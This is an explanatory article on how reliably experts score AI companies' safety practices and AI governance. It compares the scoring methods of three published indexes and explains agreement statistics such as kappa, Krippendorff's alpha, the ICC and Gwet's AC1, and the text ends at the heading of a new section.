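# Inter-rater reliability in expert assessments of AI risk and AI governance

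## How experts score AI risk and AI governance

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different people who judge the same things by the same rules give the same scores. Researchers in education, medicine and psychology have long used it to check whether two examiners would give an essay the same mark, or two doctors would read an X-ray the same way. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because much of what the public knows about AI safety rests on expert judgement. No instrument measures how responsibly a company behaves, or how likely an advanced AI system is to cause a disaster. Organisations therefore ask experts for a grade, a percentage or a probability, combine the answers, and publish a number that regulators, investors and journalists can use.

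Many of these panels score company practices, such as whether a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities, what its safety policy commits it to, and whether employees can report a problem without losing their jobs. The experts mostly read documents, and their questions already have answers, even if the company keeps them private.

Experts score national AI governance in a similar way. An expert reviews a country's AI laws, strategies and regulatory powers and answers a questionnaire about them. Few people know many legal systems well, so experts often score only their own country. This makes it hard to tell whether a low score reflects poor governance or a strict expert.

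When experts score the probability or severity of an AI risk, they are judging events that have not happened. An expert might put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 5%, or estimate how many people a particular kind of attack would kill. Experts cannot look up the answers in a document, and for rare disasters nobody may ever be able to check whose estimate was best.

### Raters, rubrics and error

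A rater is a person or language model that assigns scores. A rubric is the set of written rules that link evidence to scores. An indicator is one item to be scored, such as whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy.

Statisticians often describe a single score as a sum:

observed score = true score + rater effect + error

In symbols, *X*ᵢⱼ = *T*ᵢ + *R*ⱼ + *E*ᵢⱼ, where *i* is the company and *j* is the rater. The rater effect *R*ⱼ is a rater's stable tendency across companies, such as harshness, the tendency to score low. The error *E*ᵢⱼ is specific to one rater's judgement of one company.

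Suppose a company merits 2.5 on the American grade-point scale, which runs from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). One rater grades every company 0.4 points too low and also overlooks a document in this company's favour, which lowers its score by another 0.3. The observed score is 2.5 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.8, and nobody can recover the two deductions from the 1.8 alone. Once two raters have scored a long list of companies, it becomes possible to begin separating harshness from error. If one rater scores lower across the whole list, that difference is harshness, and the remaining scatter is error.

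"Error" here includes both slips and any considered opinion about a company that one rater holds and other raters do not share. For example, a rater who thinks lawsuits matter more than test results will give lower scores to companies with many lawsuits, but not to the others. The simple sum has no separate term for this effect, so it is included in *E*ᵢⱼ.

If every rater scores every company, a harsh rater lowers all the scores equally and the ranking stays the same, but if different raters score different companies, a rater's harshness looks like a difference between the companies. Averaging over several raters helps in both cases. With seven raters whose errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the average error is one seventh of a single rater's, though averaging does not reduce a bias that the whole panel shares.

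Reliability is the extent to which differences between observed scores come from differences between true scores. Validity is whether the score measures what its publisher says it measures. The "true score" in the sum is only the average that a company would get from all suitable raters using the same rubric. If the rubric contains the wrong question, that average will be wrong even if the raters agree perfectly.

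An example comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored AI companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling catastrophic risks. They note that xAI committed to sharing evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them. Any two careful raters would agree that xAI's framework contained the commitment, which would be good evidence of what the document says but poor evidence of what the company does.

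### Three indexes of company practice

Organizations that publish scores of AI companies use quite different procedures. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, was the latest edition listed among the institute's recent projects in early December 2026. SaferAI rates safety frameworks and, according to the institute, last updated its ratings in July 2026. Stelling and colleagues describe the scoring method for these ratings.

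The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) awards points for what developers disclose about their models. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the journal version of the paper on the first edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which came out in December 2025 and is the newest on the project's web page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

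| Source | What gets a score | Scale | Raters for each score | Agreement figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies in 6 domains (54 grades) | Letters, A+ to F | Up to 7, working separately | None |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 companies on 65 criteria (780 scores) | 0–100% in seven steps | 1, then review by 2 others | None |
| *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | 10 companies on 100 indicators (1,000 scores) | 0 or 1 | 2, working separately | 85.2%; kappa 0.67 |
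| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies on 100 indicators (1,300 scores) | 0 or 1 | 2, working separately | 89.4% |

### Separate grades, then an average

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) carry out the first stage of the AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, they chose nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4), and Information Sharing (10). They gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered.

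They arranged the evidence in grading sheets, one for each domain, with an explanation of each indicator and an entry for each company. The entries vary greatly in length. Under biological and chemical risk testing, Anthropic and OpenAI have long entries on methods and results, while the entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are just "Not Mentioned".

Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance researcher Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. In this distributed panel, the raters work separately and each may score only part of the material. A reviewer gives a company one letter grade for each domain, not one for each indicator. The sheets set an absolute scale, so in principle every company could earn an A or every company could fail. FLI converts the letters to numbers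 (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A−, and so on down to 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averages the six domains to get the overall score.

FLI sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decides which matter most. Reviewers who agree on the evidence can therefore give very different grades. For example, a company's results on safety benchmarks (standard tests of model behaviour) might deserve a 4.0 and its record of real-world incidents a 0. A reviewer who gives the benchmarks three quarters of the weight would give the company a 3.0, or a B, while one who gives the incidents three quarters of the weight would give it a 1.0, or a D.

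The reviewers' comments suggest that something like this happens in practice. In the Current Harms domain, some reviewers described good benchmark results as only "basic functionality" and stressed the lawsuits over self-harm and wrongful deaths. The 2026 edition also added an indicator on military use of AI, with evidence on every company, but according to FLI, the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. Written justifications were optional, so some reviewers may have counted military work against other companies without mentioning it.

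Fixed weights would make the experts' grades more uniform, but the weights would reflect the staff's opinion and be applied to companies with different problems. A specialist may see that one missing safeguard makes five good policies worthless. FLI acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and a consistent panel, and it has chosen discretion. As a result, a grade of C does not mean the same thing for every reviewer.

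Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, so an indicator can count for more if its domain has fewer indicators. Existential Safety has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten. If reviewers weighted indicators evenly within each domain, an indicator in Existential Safety would count for about 4.2% of the overall score and one in Information Sharing for about 1.7%.

FLI matched reviewers to domains by expertise, so not every reviewer graded every domain. This should have little effect on the ranking within a domain if the same reviewers graded all nine companies, because a harsh reviewer would lower all nine grades alike. Comparisons between domains are less reliable because some domains may have had stricter graders. FLI concludes that Existential Safety is the industry's weakest domain, but stricter grading there would also lower its grades. The reviewers' comments do suggest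 a real weakness, since they found no explicit safety strategy even at the three best companies. But readers cannot tell from the published grades alone how much of the gap between domains is due to differences among graders.

A shared outlook on the panel would be even harder to detect. FLI concedes that panellists' backgrounds shape their judgements. Reviewers who all worry a great deal about extreme risks could agree closely on a failing grade that other experts would find too severe, and measuring agreement within the panel would not reveal the difference.

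FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, and its description of the method doesn't include an agreement statistic, the range of grades or the number of reviewers per domain. Readers can see signs of disagreement only in the unattributed comments. The clearest example is whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, for which the sheets contained almost no evidence. Some reviewers saw "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies either. The rubric didn't specify whether missing evidence should count against a company, and reviewers treated it differently.

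Confidentiality probably helps reviewers to be frank about companies they may deal with professionally, but FLI could still publish a measure of their agreement. It holds several separate grades for the same company and domain, which a reliability estimate requires, and a single coefficient for the whole panel would not reveal any reviewer's grades.

### One scorer, then reviewers

SaferAI breaks the judgement into much smaller pieces. Its 65 criteria come from a risk management framework that adapts practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is that a company defines its risk tolerance at least in words. To meet it, the company's framework must state the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, perhaps as economic damage for cyberattacks or as a number of deaths for biological weapons.

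Scores can be 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues wanted to distinguish companies that ignore a topic from those that barely mention it. Firm promises score higher than loose ones, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The researchers assign a weight to each criterion and weight the four dimensions of risk management equally.

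One researcher gave the initial scores for three dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment. A second did the same for risk governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores to check that the reasons were sound and that similar wording had received similar scores across companies.

When one person scores all twelve companies on a criterion, that person's harshness affects every company equally, so it should not change the ranking on that criterion. But because each dimension has its own scorer, differences between dimensions could partly reflect differences between scorers. Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion. It was 75% for risk governance and between 39% and 54% for the other three dimensions. They suggest this is because companies can borrow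 governance practices from older industries, whereas methods of AI risk analysis are still immature.

That is plausible, but risk governance is also the only dimension that the second researcher scored, and more generous scoring could also explain the higher top score. The medians suggest that the second researcher was not more generous overall, since the median company scored 20% on governance and between 16% and 21% on the other dimensions. But the second researcher could still have been more generous to only the strongest companies. Having both researchers score a sample from every dimension would have settled the question.

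Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the border between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp, and that reasonable evaluators might disagree about ambiguous wording. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, one of the twelve companies, to write its framework. In the sum above, this could contribute to error rather than harshness, because any sympathy would raise one company's scores and leave the other eleven unchanged. Review by colleagues offers limited protection against this because they belong to the same organisation.

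They report only that they "iterated until disagreements were minimal" between raters. They don't say how many disagreements there were at the start, and the procedure they describe would not have produced a reliable count, because one person set each initial score and the reviewers saw that score and the reasons for it. Reviewing "50%, because the framework describes regular audits" is easier than scoring the text from scratch. The first score acts as an anchor, and a reviewer who might have chosen 25% alone may well accept 50%.

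SaferAI publishes enough detail for others to test its scores. For every score, the researchers provide the quotations they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, more than 100,000 words in all. An outsider could give the same frameworks and checklists to a new rater, hide the original scores, and measure the agreement. Outsiders cannot do this with FLI's grades because they have no individual grades to compare with their own.

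The SaferAI and FLI scores also show that two indexes can disagree without being unreliable. FLI rated Google DeepMind above Meta, while Stelling and colleagues placed Meta a point higher and attribute the difference to scope. SaferAI scored only the written frameworks, and Meta's had more explicit commitments on some points. FLI also assesses research, testing and conduct. In the Safety Frameworks domain, FLI's own reviewers assign the grades, but they use SaferAI's indicators and draw on its evidence. If both indexes gave a framework a low mark, FLI's mark would therefore not be fully independent confirmation of SaferAI's.

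### Two scorers for every item

The FMTI uses narrower questions, such as whether a developer discloses how much computing power it used to train its main model. Each indicator is scored one point or zero. To earn the point in the 2023 edition, a developer had to state the information explicitly in its own public documents or point clearly to where it was. A developer that openly said it did not do something, such as collect user feedback, generally earned the point too, because the index measures disclosure rather than good conduct.

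The researchers chose this all-or-nothing scale partly to make scoring more reliable. Deciding whether a disclosure meets the standard leaves less room for personal judgement than choosing among several levels of quality. However, a thorough disclosure and a barely adequate one receive the same point.

In 2023 two researchers separately scored each of the ten companies on each of the 100 indicators. They recorded the source and a written justification for every score. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 items and disagreed on 148, or about 15 per company.

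The raw agreement percentage somewhat overstates the scorers' reliability, because people who award points at random also agree quite often. The average company scored 37 out of 100, and two scorers who each awarded points at random at that rate would agree on about 53% of items. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement; it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives a kappa of 0.67 before discussion, which counts as "substantial" on a common scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977.

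The disagreements arose mainly because one researcher had missed a relevant document or because both had seen the same text but read the indicator differently. The paper does not report how many disagreements had each cause. The breakdown matters because better searching fixes missed documents, but only a clearer rubric fixes differing readings of an indicator.

For the 2025 edition, two team members again scored each item independently. Wan and colleagues report that the scorers disagreed on 138 of 1,300 items, an agreement rate of 89.4%, compared with 85.3% in 2024. They don't report kappa, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Companies averaged about 31 points before they responded to their initial scores. Two scorers who each awarded points at random on 31% of items would agree on about 57% of items, so 89.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.75, assuming that both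 scorers awarded points equally often.

The improvement looks real, though it may come more from the questions than from the scorers, since the team had rewritten most of the indicators and made several of them more specific. The scorers also belonged to the team that designed the index. Outsiders who had only the written rubric, without months of discussion about what each definition meant, might agree less often.

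The figure also does not cover mistakes in the evidence. The scorers in 2025 worked from a prepared report on each company. Seven companies wrote their own, and the FMTI team compiled the other six from public sources. For those six, the team also used a language model as a search agent. On average, it found relevant information that the human searchers had missed for 13 of a company's 100 indicators, and the team added this to the reports before scoring. Without it, both scorers might have wrongly given a zero on some of those indicators, and their scores would still have agreed.

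### Why reconciled scores give no reliability estimate

The two FMTI researchers scored separately, then discussed each item on which they differed and agreed on one answer. SaferAI's team reached its final scores through repeated review. Both are sensible ways to produce a good score, because a researcher who overlooked a document will usually change their answer once a colleague points to it.

But a reliability estimate needs at least two independent scores of the same item, because it is based on how often they differ. Discussion replaces the two scores with one. Agreement calculated from the settled scores would be 100%, whether the researchers had first differed on one item in a hundred or on half of them. SaferAI's remark about minimal disagreement has the same limitation. The team kept going until little disagreement remained, so the remark doesn't show how closely they agreed at the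 start.

The discussion itself can also affect the score. If one researcher is more senior, more stubborn or better prepared, the pair may settle on that person's reading of an unclear indicator. Another pair starting from the same two scores could reach the opposite answer with equal confidence. To find out how reliable consensus scores are, an organisation would have to ask two separate teams to score and discuss the same companies, then compare the results. Neither FMTI nor SaferAI describes such a test.

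The kappa of 0.67 therefore measures agreement between individual scorers in 2023, not the reliability of the scores that the FMTI published. The published scores are probably more reliable, since discussion should have resolved most disagreements caused by one scorer missing a document. The size of the improvement depends on what share of the disagreements were about interpretation, which is unknown.

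The agreement figures describe scores given before the companies see their results and can respond. In 2023, eight of the ten companies contested an average of 8.75 scores each, and their totals rose by an average of 1.25 points. In 2025, the companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. Much of that increase may reflect new disclosure rather than scoring mistakes, so it does not measure rater error. However, the 89.4% agreement figure refers to scores that changed considerably before publication.

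Company responses also correct mistakes unevenly. Companies have reason to dispute points they wrongly lost but not to mention points they wrongly gained, so errors in their favour are more likely to remain unless the researchers catch them in their own final checks.

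## How agreement between raters is measured

The FMTI's percent agreement and kappa both describe yes/no scores. Statisticians have other coefficients for grades, percentages and larger panels. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark warn that the same dataset can be labelled anything from "poor" to "almost perfect" depending on the coefficient. Researchers who want to defend a scoring method could therefore pick whichever coefficient gives the best label.

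### Yes/no indicators

Percent agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same score. Subtracting it from 100% shows how often their scores differ.

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance if each rater kept the same overall share of yeses but assigned them at random. If rater 1 says yes to a share *a* of the indicators and rater 2 to a share *b*, then *p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

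Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) suggest in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that kappa is often easier to understand in terms of disagreement. The quantity 1 − κ is the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. The FMTI's kappa of 0.67 in 2023 therefore means that its two scorers disagreed about a third as often as two people scoring at random.

With more than two raters, researchers usually average over all the pairs. Vanbelle and colleagues illustrate this with five hypothetical obstetricians who sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. On average, a pair agrees on 73% of the traces, with a kappa of 0.45. One obstetrician calls traces abnormal far more often than the others do. Without that person, average agreement rises to 88% and kappa to 0.75. An average can therefore hide that most of the disagreement involves one rater.

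### Letter grades and percentages

Ordinary kappa treats an A against a B as no better than an A against an F. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The researcher sets a penalty for each pair of grades, often the square of the number of steps between them, and calculates:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

Suppose two raters grade ten companies. Rater 1 gives two As, three Bs, three Cs and two Ds. Rater 2 grades one A company, one B company and one C company a letter lower, and gives the other seven the same grades as Rater 1. Chance agreement is 26%, so ordinary kappa is (0.70 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.59. With squared penalties, the average observed penalty is 0.30 and the average by chance is 2.10, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.30/2.10 = 0.86.

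Weighted kappa can be high even when raters often disagree, provided their scores are close. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) scored AI models for satellite and map data, and its raters disagreed most about how easily users could access and deploy them. All of those disagreements were one level apart, and weighted kappa was 0.912. Such small disagreements matter if a single level separates a pass from a fail.

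Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average distance between two scores for the same item. *D*ₑ is the average distance between two scores picked at random from the whole set, regardless of item or rater. The researcher chooses a distance that fits the scale, such as 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch with unordered categories, a distance based on ranks for ordered grades, or the squared difference for numbers. Alpha works with any number of raters, even when some scores are missing, because it needs only pairs of scores for the same item. Items with only one score are excluded.

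The intraclass correlation (ICC) uses the sum from the previous section, in which an observed score is a true score *T* plus a rater effect *R* and an error *E*. If these three parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up, and the reliability of one rater's score is the share that comes from *T*:

ICC(2,1) = Var(*T*) / [Var(*T*) + Var(*R*) + Var(*E*)]

For the mean of *k* raters, the two rater terms shrink:

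ICC(2,*k*) = Var(*T*) / [Var(*T*) + (Var(*R*) + Var(*E*)) / *k*]

The "2" in ICC(2,1) means that the same raters score every company and that the researcher treats them as a sample from a larger pool of possible raters. In the example of ten companies, with an A worth 4 points and a D worth 1, the estimated variance is 1.00 between companies, 0.03 from differences in the raters' harshness, and 0.12 from error. ICC(2,1), for a single rater, is 1.00/1.15 = 0.87, and ICC(2,2), for the mean of the two raters, is 0.93.

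Some versions of the ICC leave out Var(*R*), which would raise the single-rater figure in the example to 0.90. Statisticians say these versions measure consistency rather than agreement. They make sense only if the ranking is all that matters and every rater scores every company.

| Scores | Suitable measure | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no indicators | Percent agreement together with Cohen's kappa | Kappa is low when nearly all answers are the same |
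| Letter grades | Weighted kappa for two raters, or alpha with a rank distance for more | The researcher chooses the penalties |
| Percentages or grade points | ICC(2,1) for one rater, ICC(2,*k*) for a published average | The two figures can differ greatly |
| Panels where each rater scores only part | Alpha, or an ICC from a model that allows gaps | Items need at least two raters, and the raters' lists should overlap |

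ICC(2,*k*) would best fit the averaged domain grades in the AI Safety Index, with *k* as the number of reviewers who graded the domain. On a plain percentage scale, the gap between 0.1% and 1% has almost no effect on an ICC compared with the gap between 40% and 50%, even though one estimate is ten times the other. Researchers can give such gaps between small probabilities more weight by converting the probabilities to log odds before they calculate the ICC.

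Researchers sometimes analyse incomplete ratings as if every rater had scored every item, which ten Hove and colleagues call inappropriate. *How to estimate ICCs for interrater reliability from incomplete designs*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, uses simulations to compare ways of estimating an ICC from incomplete ratings. For continuous scores, they prefer maximum likelihood, which finds the variances that make the observed scores most probable. For yes/no scores, they found a slower Bayesian simulation method more accurate. Neither method works if each country has only one expert, who scores no other country, because then no item has two scores.

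In the example of ten companies, alpha with squared distances is 0.86, almost the same as weighted kappa and ICC(2,1). The coefficients diverge when some raters are much harsher than others. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 language-model answers to mental-health prompts. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists rated each answer on eight five-point scales.

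One scale covered "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly an answer stated the limits of what a language model can do. Its ICC(2,1) was 0.087 and its alpha was −0.203. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while another spread the scores over 3, 4 and 5. The negative alpha means that two psychiatrists' scores for the same answer were typically further apart than two scores drawn at random from the whole set. Jafari and colleagues attribute this to structured disagreement about what an AI system should do. The small positive ICC shows that the psychiatrists' scores still tended slightly to rise and fall together, so the negative alpha probably comes mostly from differences in their average scores.

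### High agreement with a low kappa

Kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree. Suppose two raters answer yes or no for each indicator in two sets of 100. In each set, they agree on 85 indicators, only rater 1 says yes on 7, and only rater 2 says yes on 8. If one set is balanced between yeses and noes and the other contains very few yeses, kappa is lower for the second set.

| | Balanced set | Few yeses |
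|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 2 |
| Both say no | 45 | 83 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.1% | 82.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Kappa with chance fixed at 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Agreement on yes | 84% | 21% |
| Agreement on no | 86% | 92% |

In the balanced set, rater 1 says yes 47 times and rater 2 says yes 48 times. Chance agreement is 0.47 × 0.48 + 0.53 × 0.52 = 0.501, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) = 0.70. In the set with few yeses, the raters say yes only 9 and 10 times. Because both say no so often, they would agree on most items by chance. Chance agreement is 0.09 × 0.10 + 0.91 × 0.90 = 0.828, which leaves little room for agreement above chance, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) = 0.13.

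Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it's common in evaluations of AI. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, the raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, yet the paper reports a kappa of 0.00 for both. Complete agreement can give that result only if both raters gave all 14 models the same score, and kappa is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, not zero. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, can have the same problem. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 on one scale, although the two annotators gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

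One remedy is to fix chance agreement at 50%, as if raters guessed by tossing a fair coin. Kappa then becomes 2*p*ₒ − 1, which is 0.70 for both sets. This version depends only on percent agreement, so it adds no new information.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a more elaborate coefficient, AC1. Gwet objects that Cohen's formula estimates chance agreement from all the scores, as if every one of them were a guess. AC1 instead assumes that raters toss a coin on some difficult items and are certain about the rest. Its formula has the same form as kappa's but a different chance term:

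AC1 = (*p*ₒ − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average share of yeses. In the set with few yeses, π is 0.095 and γ is 0.172, so AC1 is 0.82. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa did. They recommend AC1 for small, lopsided samples.

*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) argues that AC1 and kappa measure different things. For two raters with the same share of yeses, γ is the rate at which they would disagree by chance. For a given level of observed agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the answers become more lopsided, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. In the paper's example, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is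 0.76.

The objection also applies to the set with few yeses. If the two raters had assigned their 9 and 10 yeses at random, they would be expected to agree on 82.8% of indicators, and AC1 would be 0.79. Their actual AC1 of 0.82 is barely higher. Gwet's model also gives an odd result for the balanced set, where the raters agreed on 85% of the items. Gwet approximates the share of items that involve coin-tossing as 4π(1 − π), which is more than 99% for that set.

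The low kappa reflects a real problem. At least one rater said yes on 17 of the indicators with few yeses, but both said yes on only 2 of them, so neither rater's list is a reliable guide to which safeguards a company has in place. However, 15% is the right figure for how often a second rater would change a score. Separate agreement rates for yes and no, which Vanbelle and colleagues recommend when one answer is rare, show this pattern. The rate for yes is the number of joint yeses divided by the average number of yeses per rater, or 2/9.5 = 21%. Publishers could avoid most of the argument over coefficients by printing the counts for all four combinations of the two raters' answers.

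### How much averaging helps

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows when a panel averages its scores. The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published it separately in 1910. If one rater has reliability ρ₁, the mean of *k* raters has reliability:

ρₖ = *k*ρ₁ / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ₁]

The formula follows from the two ICC equations, since averaging leaves the variance between companies unchanged and divides the rater variance by *k*. For the three psychiatrists, Jafari and colleagues report an ICC(2,1) of 0.269 over all eight scales together and an ICC(2,3) of 0.525. The formula reproduces this, since with ρ₁ = 0.27, three raters give 0.81/1.54 = 0.53. Seven raters would give 0.72, ten would give 0.79, and eleven would be needed to reach 0.80. On the boundaries scale, where the single-rater ICC is 0.087, reaching 0.80 would take 42 raters.

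Single-rater reliability is often low when experts assess AI systems. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters scored chatbot answers about recovery from spinal surgery. For patient safety, the ICC was 0.246 for a single rater, ICC(2,1), and 0.494 for the average of all three, ICC(2,3). A reader who sees only "ICC = 0.49" cannot tell how reliable one rater was. The choice of which figure to emphasize should depend on how the published scores are produced. ICC(2,*k*) applies if an index publishes the average of *k* raters' scores, but only ICC(2,1) applies if one person scores each company.

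The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Averaging does not remove mistakes that all the raters share, which might come from the same inaccurate press report. Shared mistakes also inflate the estimated reliability, because they look like real differences between companies.

Suppose 20% of the variance in single scores comes from true differences, 7% from mistakes that all the raters share and 73% from independent error. The estimated single-rater reliability would be 0.27, and the Spearman-Brown formula would give 0.80 for the average of eleven raters. But true differences would make up only 59% of the variance in that average, and adding more raters could not raise that share above 74%. Seven reviewers from similar organisations may share mistakes, so their average score may be less accurate than the formula suggests.

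Jafari and colleagues doubt that larger panels would solve the problem in their study, because the psychiatrists held different but coherent views of good care. More raters could still make the average rating more reproducible. If the formula's assumptions held, another eleven psychiatrists from the same pool would produce much the same ranking of answers. But the average might match no psychiatrist's view, and a high ICC(2,*k*) would not show that the average was the right standard for an AI system.

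### When the companies are alike

Reliability depends on how much the companies differ as well as how much the raters disagree. In the example of ten companies, the variance between companies was 1.00 and the rater variance was 0.15, so ICC(2,1) was 0.87. If the same raters graded ten companies with a variance of only 0.10, and the rater variance stayed at 0.15, ICC(2,1) would fall to 0.10/0.25 = 0.40. The raters would disagree no more than before, but their disagreement would now be larger than the differences between the companies.

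Research on grant applications shows that reliability estimates can be misleading when the rated items are all of similar quality. In a mock review of 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already funded, the estimated reliability between reviewers was exactly zero, and other researchers cited the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) analysed reviews of 72 applications to a biomedical programme and 2,076 applications to the NIH, including both strong and weak proposals. Reliability was above 0.6 in both datasets, but estimates of zero became quite likely when only the best proposals were kept. The paper also showed that an estimate can be zero by chance when each proposal has only a few reviewers, even if the true reliability is higher.

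The kappa paradox is the yes/no version of this effect. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts Gwet's objection with Kraemer and colleagues' 2002 view that high reliability is very difficult to achieve, whatever the measure, when the subjects are very similar. The effect can also raise a coefficient. The single-rater ICCs for the psychiatrists' eight scales average 0.21, but the figure for all the scales together is 0.27. Scores were typically much higher on some scales than on others, so pooling them probably widened the range and raised the coefficient.

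This means that a low coefficient in a domain where every AI company gets a D or an F doesn't necessarily mean the grading was careless. It also makes coefficients from different indexes hard to compare. An index that includes both leading developers and companies with no safety policy can have a higher coefficient than one that covers only the leaders, even if its raters disagree just as much. Publishing the rater variance in grade points would help. In both versions of the example, its square root is about 0.4 of a point, even though the ICC falls from 0.87 to 0.40.

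Erosheva and colleagues recommend against estimating reliability from a restricted range in typical peer review. That advice is sound for judging reviewers, but a reader asking which of the three leading AI companies is safest needs to know how well the panel can distinguish those three. A high coefficient for all nine companies may come mostly from the gap between the best and the worst.

### Where "poor" and "substantial" come from

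The most popular labels for kappa values come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called values below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example.

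In that example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patients into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients. Cohen's kappa for these counts is about 0.21 and 0.30. Both values are labeled "fair" agreement, even though the neurologists disagreed on more than half of the patients in each group. The labels have spread far beyond neurology. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes that the 1977 paper has more than 92,000 citations, although its scale is based on personal experience and does not account for the number of raters, categories and subjects.

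Other conventions set different thresholds. Jafari and colleagues use Cicchetti's guidelines, under which an ICC below 0.40 is "poor", 0.40 to 0.59 "fair", 0.60 to 0.74 "good" and anything higher "excellent". For alpha, Krippendorff usually advises relying on data at 0.80 or above, drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and rejecting anything lower. The FMTI's 0.67 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, but an alpha of 0.67 would barely support tentative conclusions. The spinal surgery study's patient-safety ICC of 0.494 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, "fair" on Cicchetti's and "poor" by Koo and Li's criteria, which the study uses.

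The same ratings can get a higher agreement label under a different coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality-disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same disorder. On Landis and Koch's scale, the first value is "moderate" agreement and the second is "substantial". Vach and Gerke object to applying these labels to AC1, because Landis and Koch devised them for kappa, which is usually lower.

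A label also does not show how uncertain the estimate is. For the five obstetricians and 20 heart traces, the kappa of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.67, which spans "fair" to "substantial". The AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, so a coefficient for one of its domains could be just as uncertain.

A reliability threshold is easier to defend if it depends on the decision the ratings will inform. An index that only separates the leading companies from the lagging ones can use ratings that would be far too unreliable for a regulator who planned to penalise every company graded below a C.

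## Why experts with the same evidence give different scores

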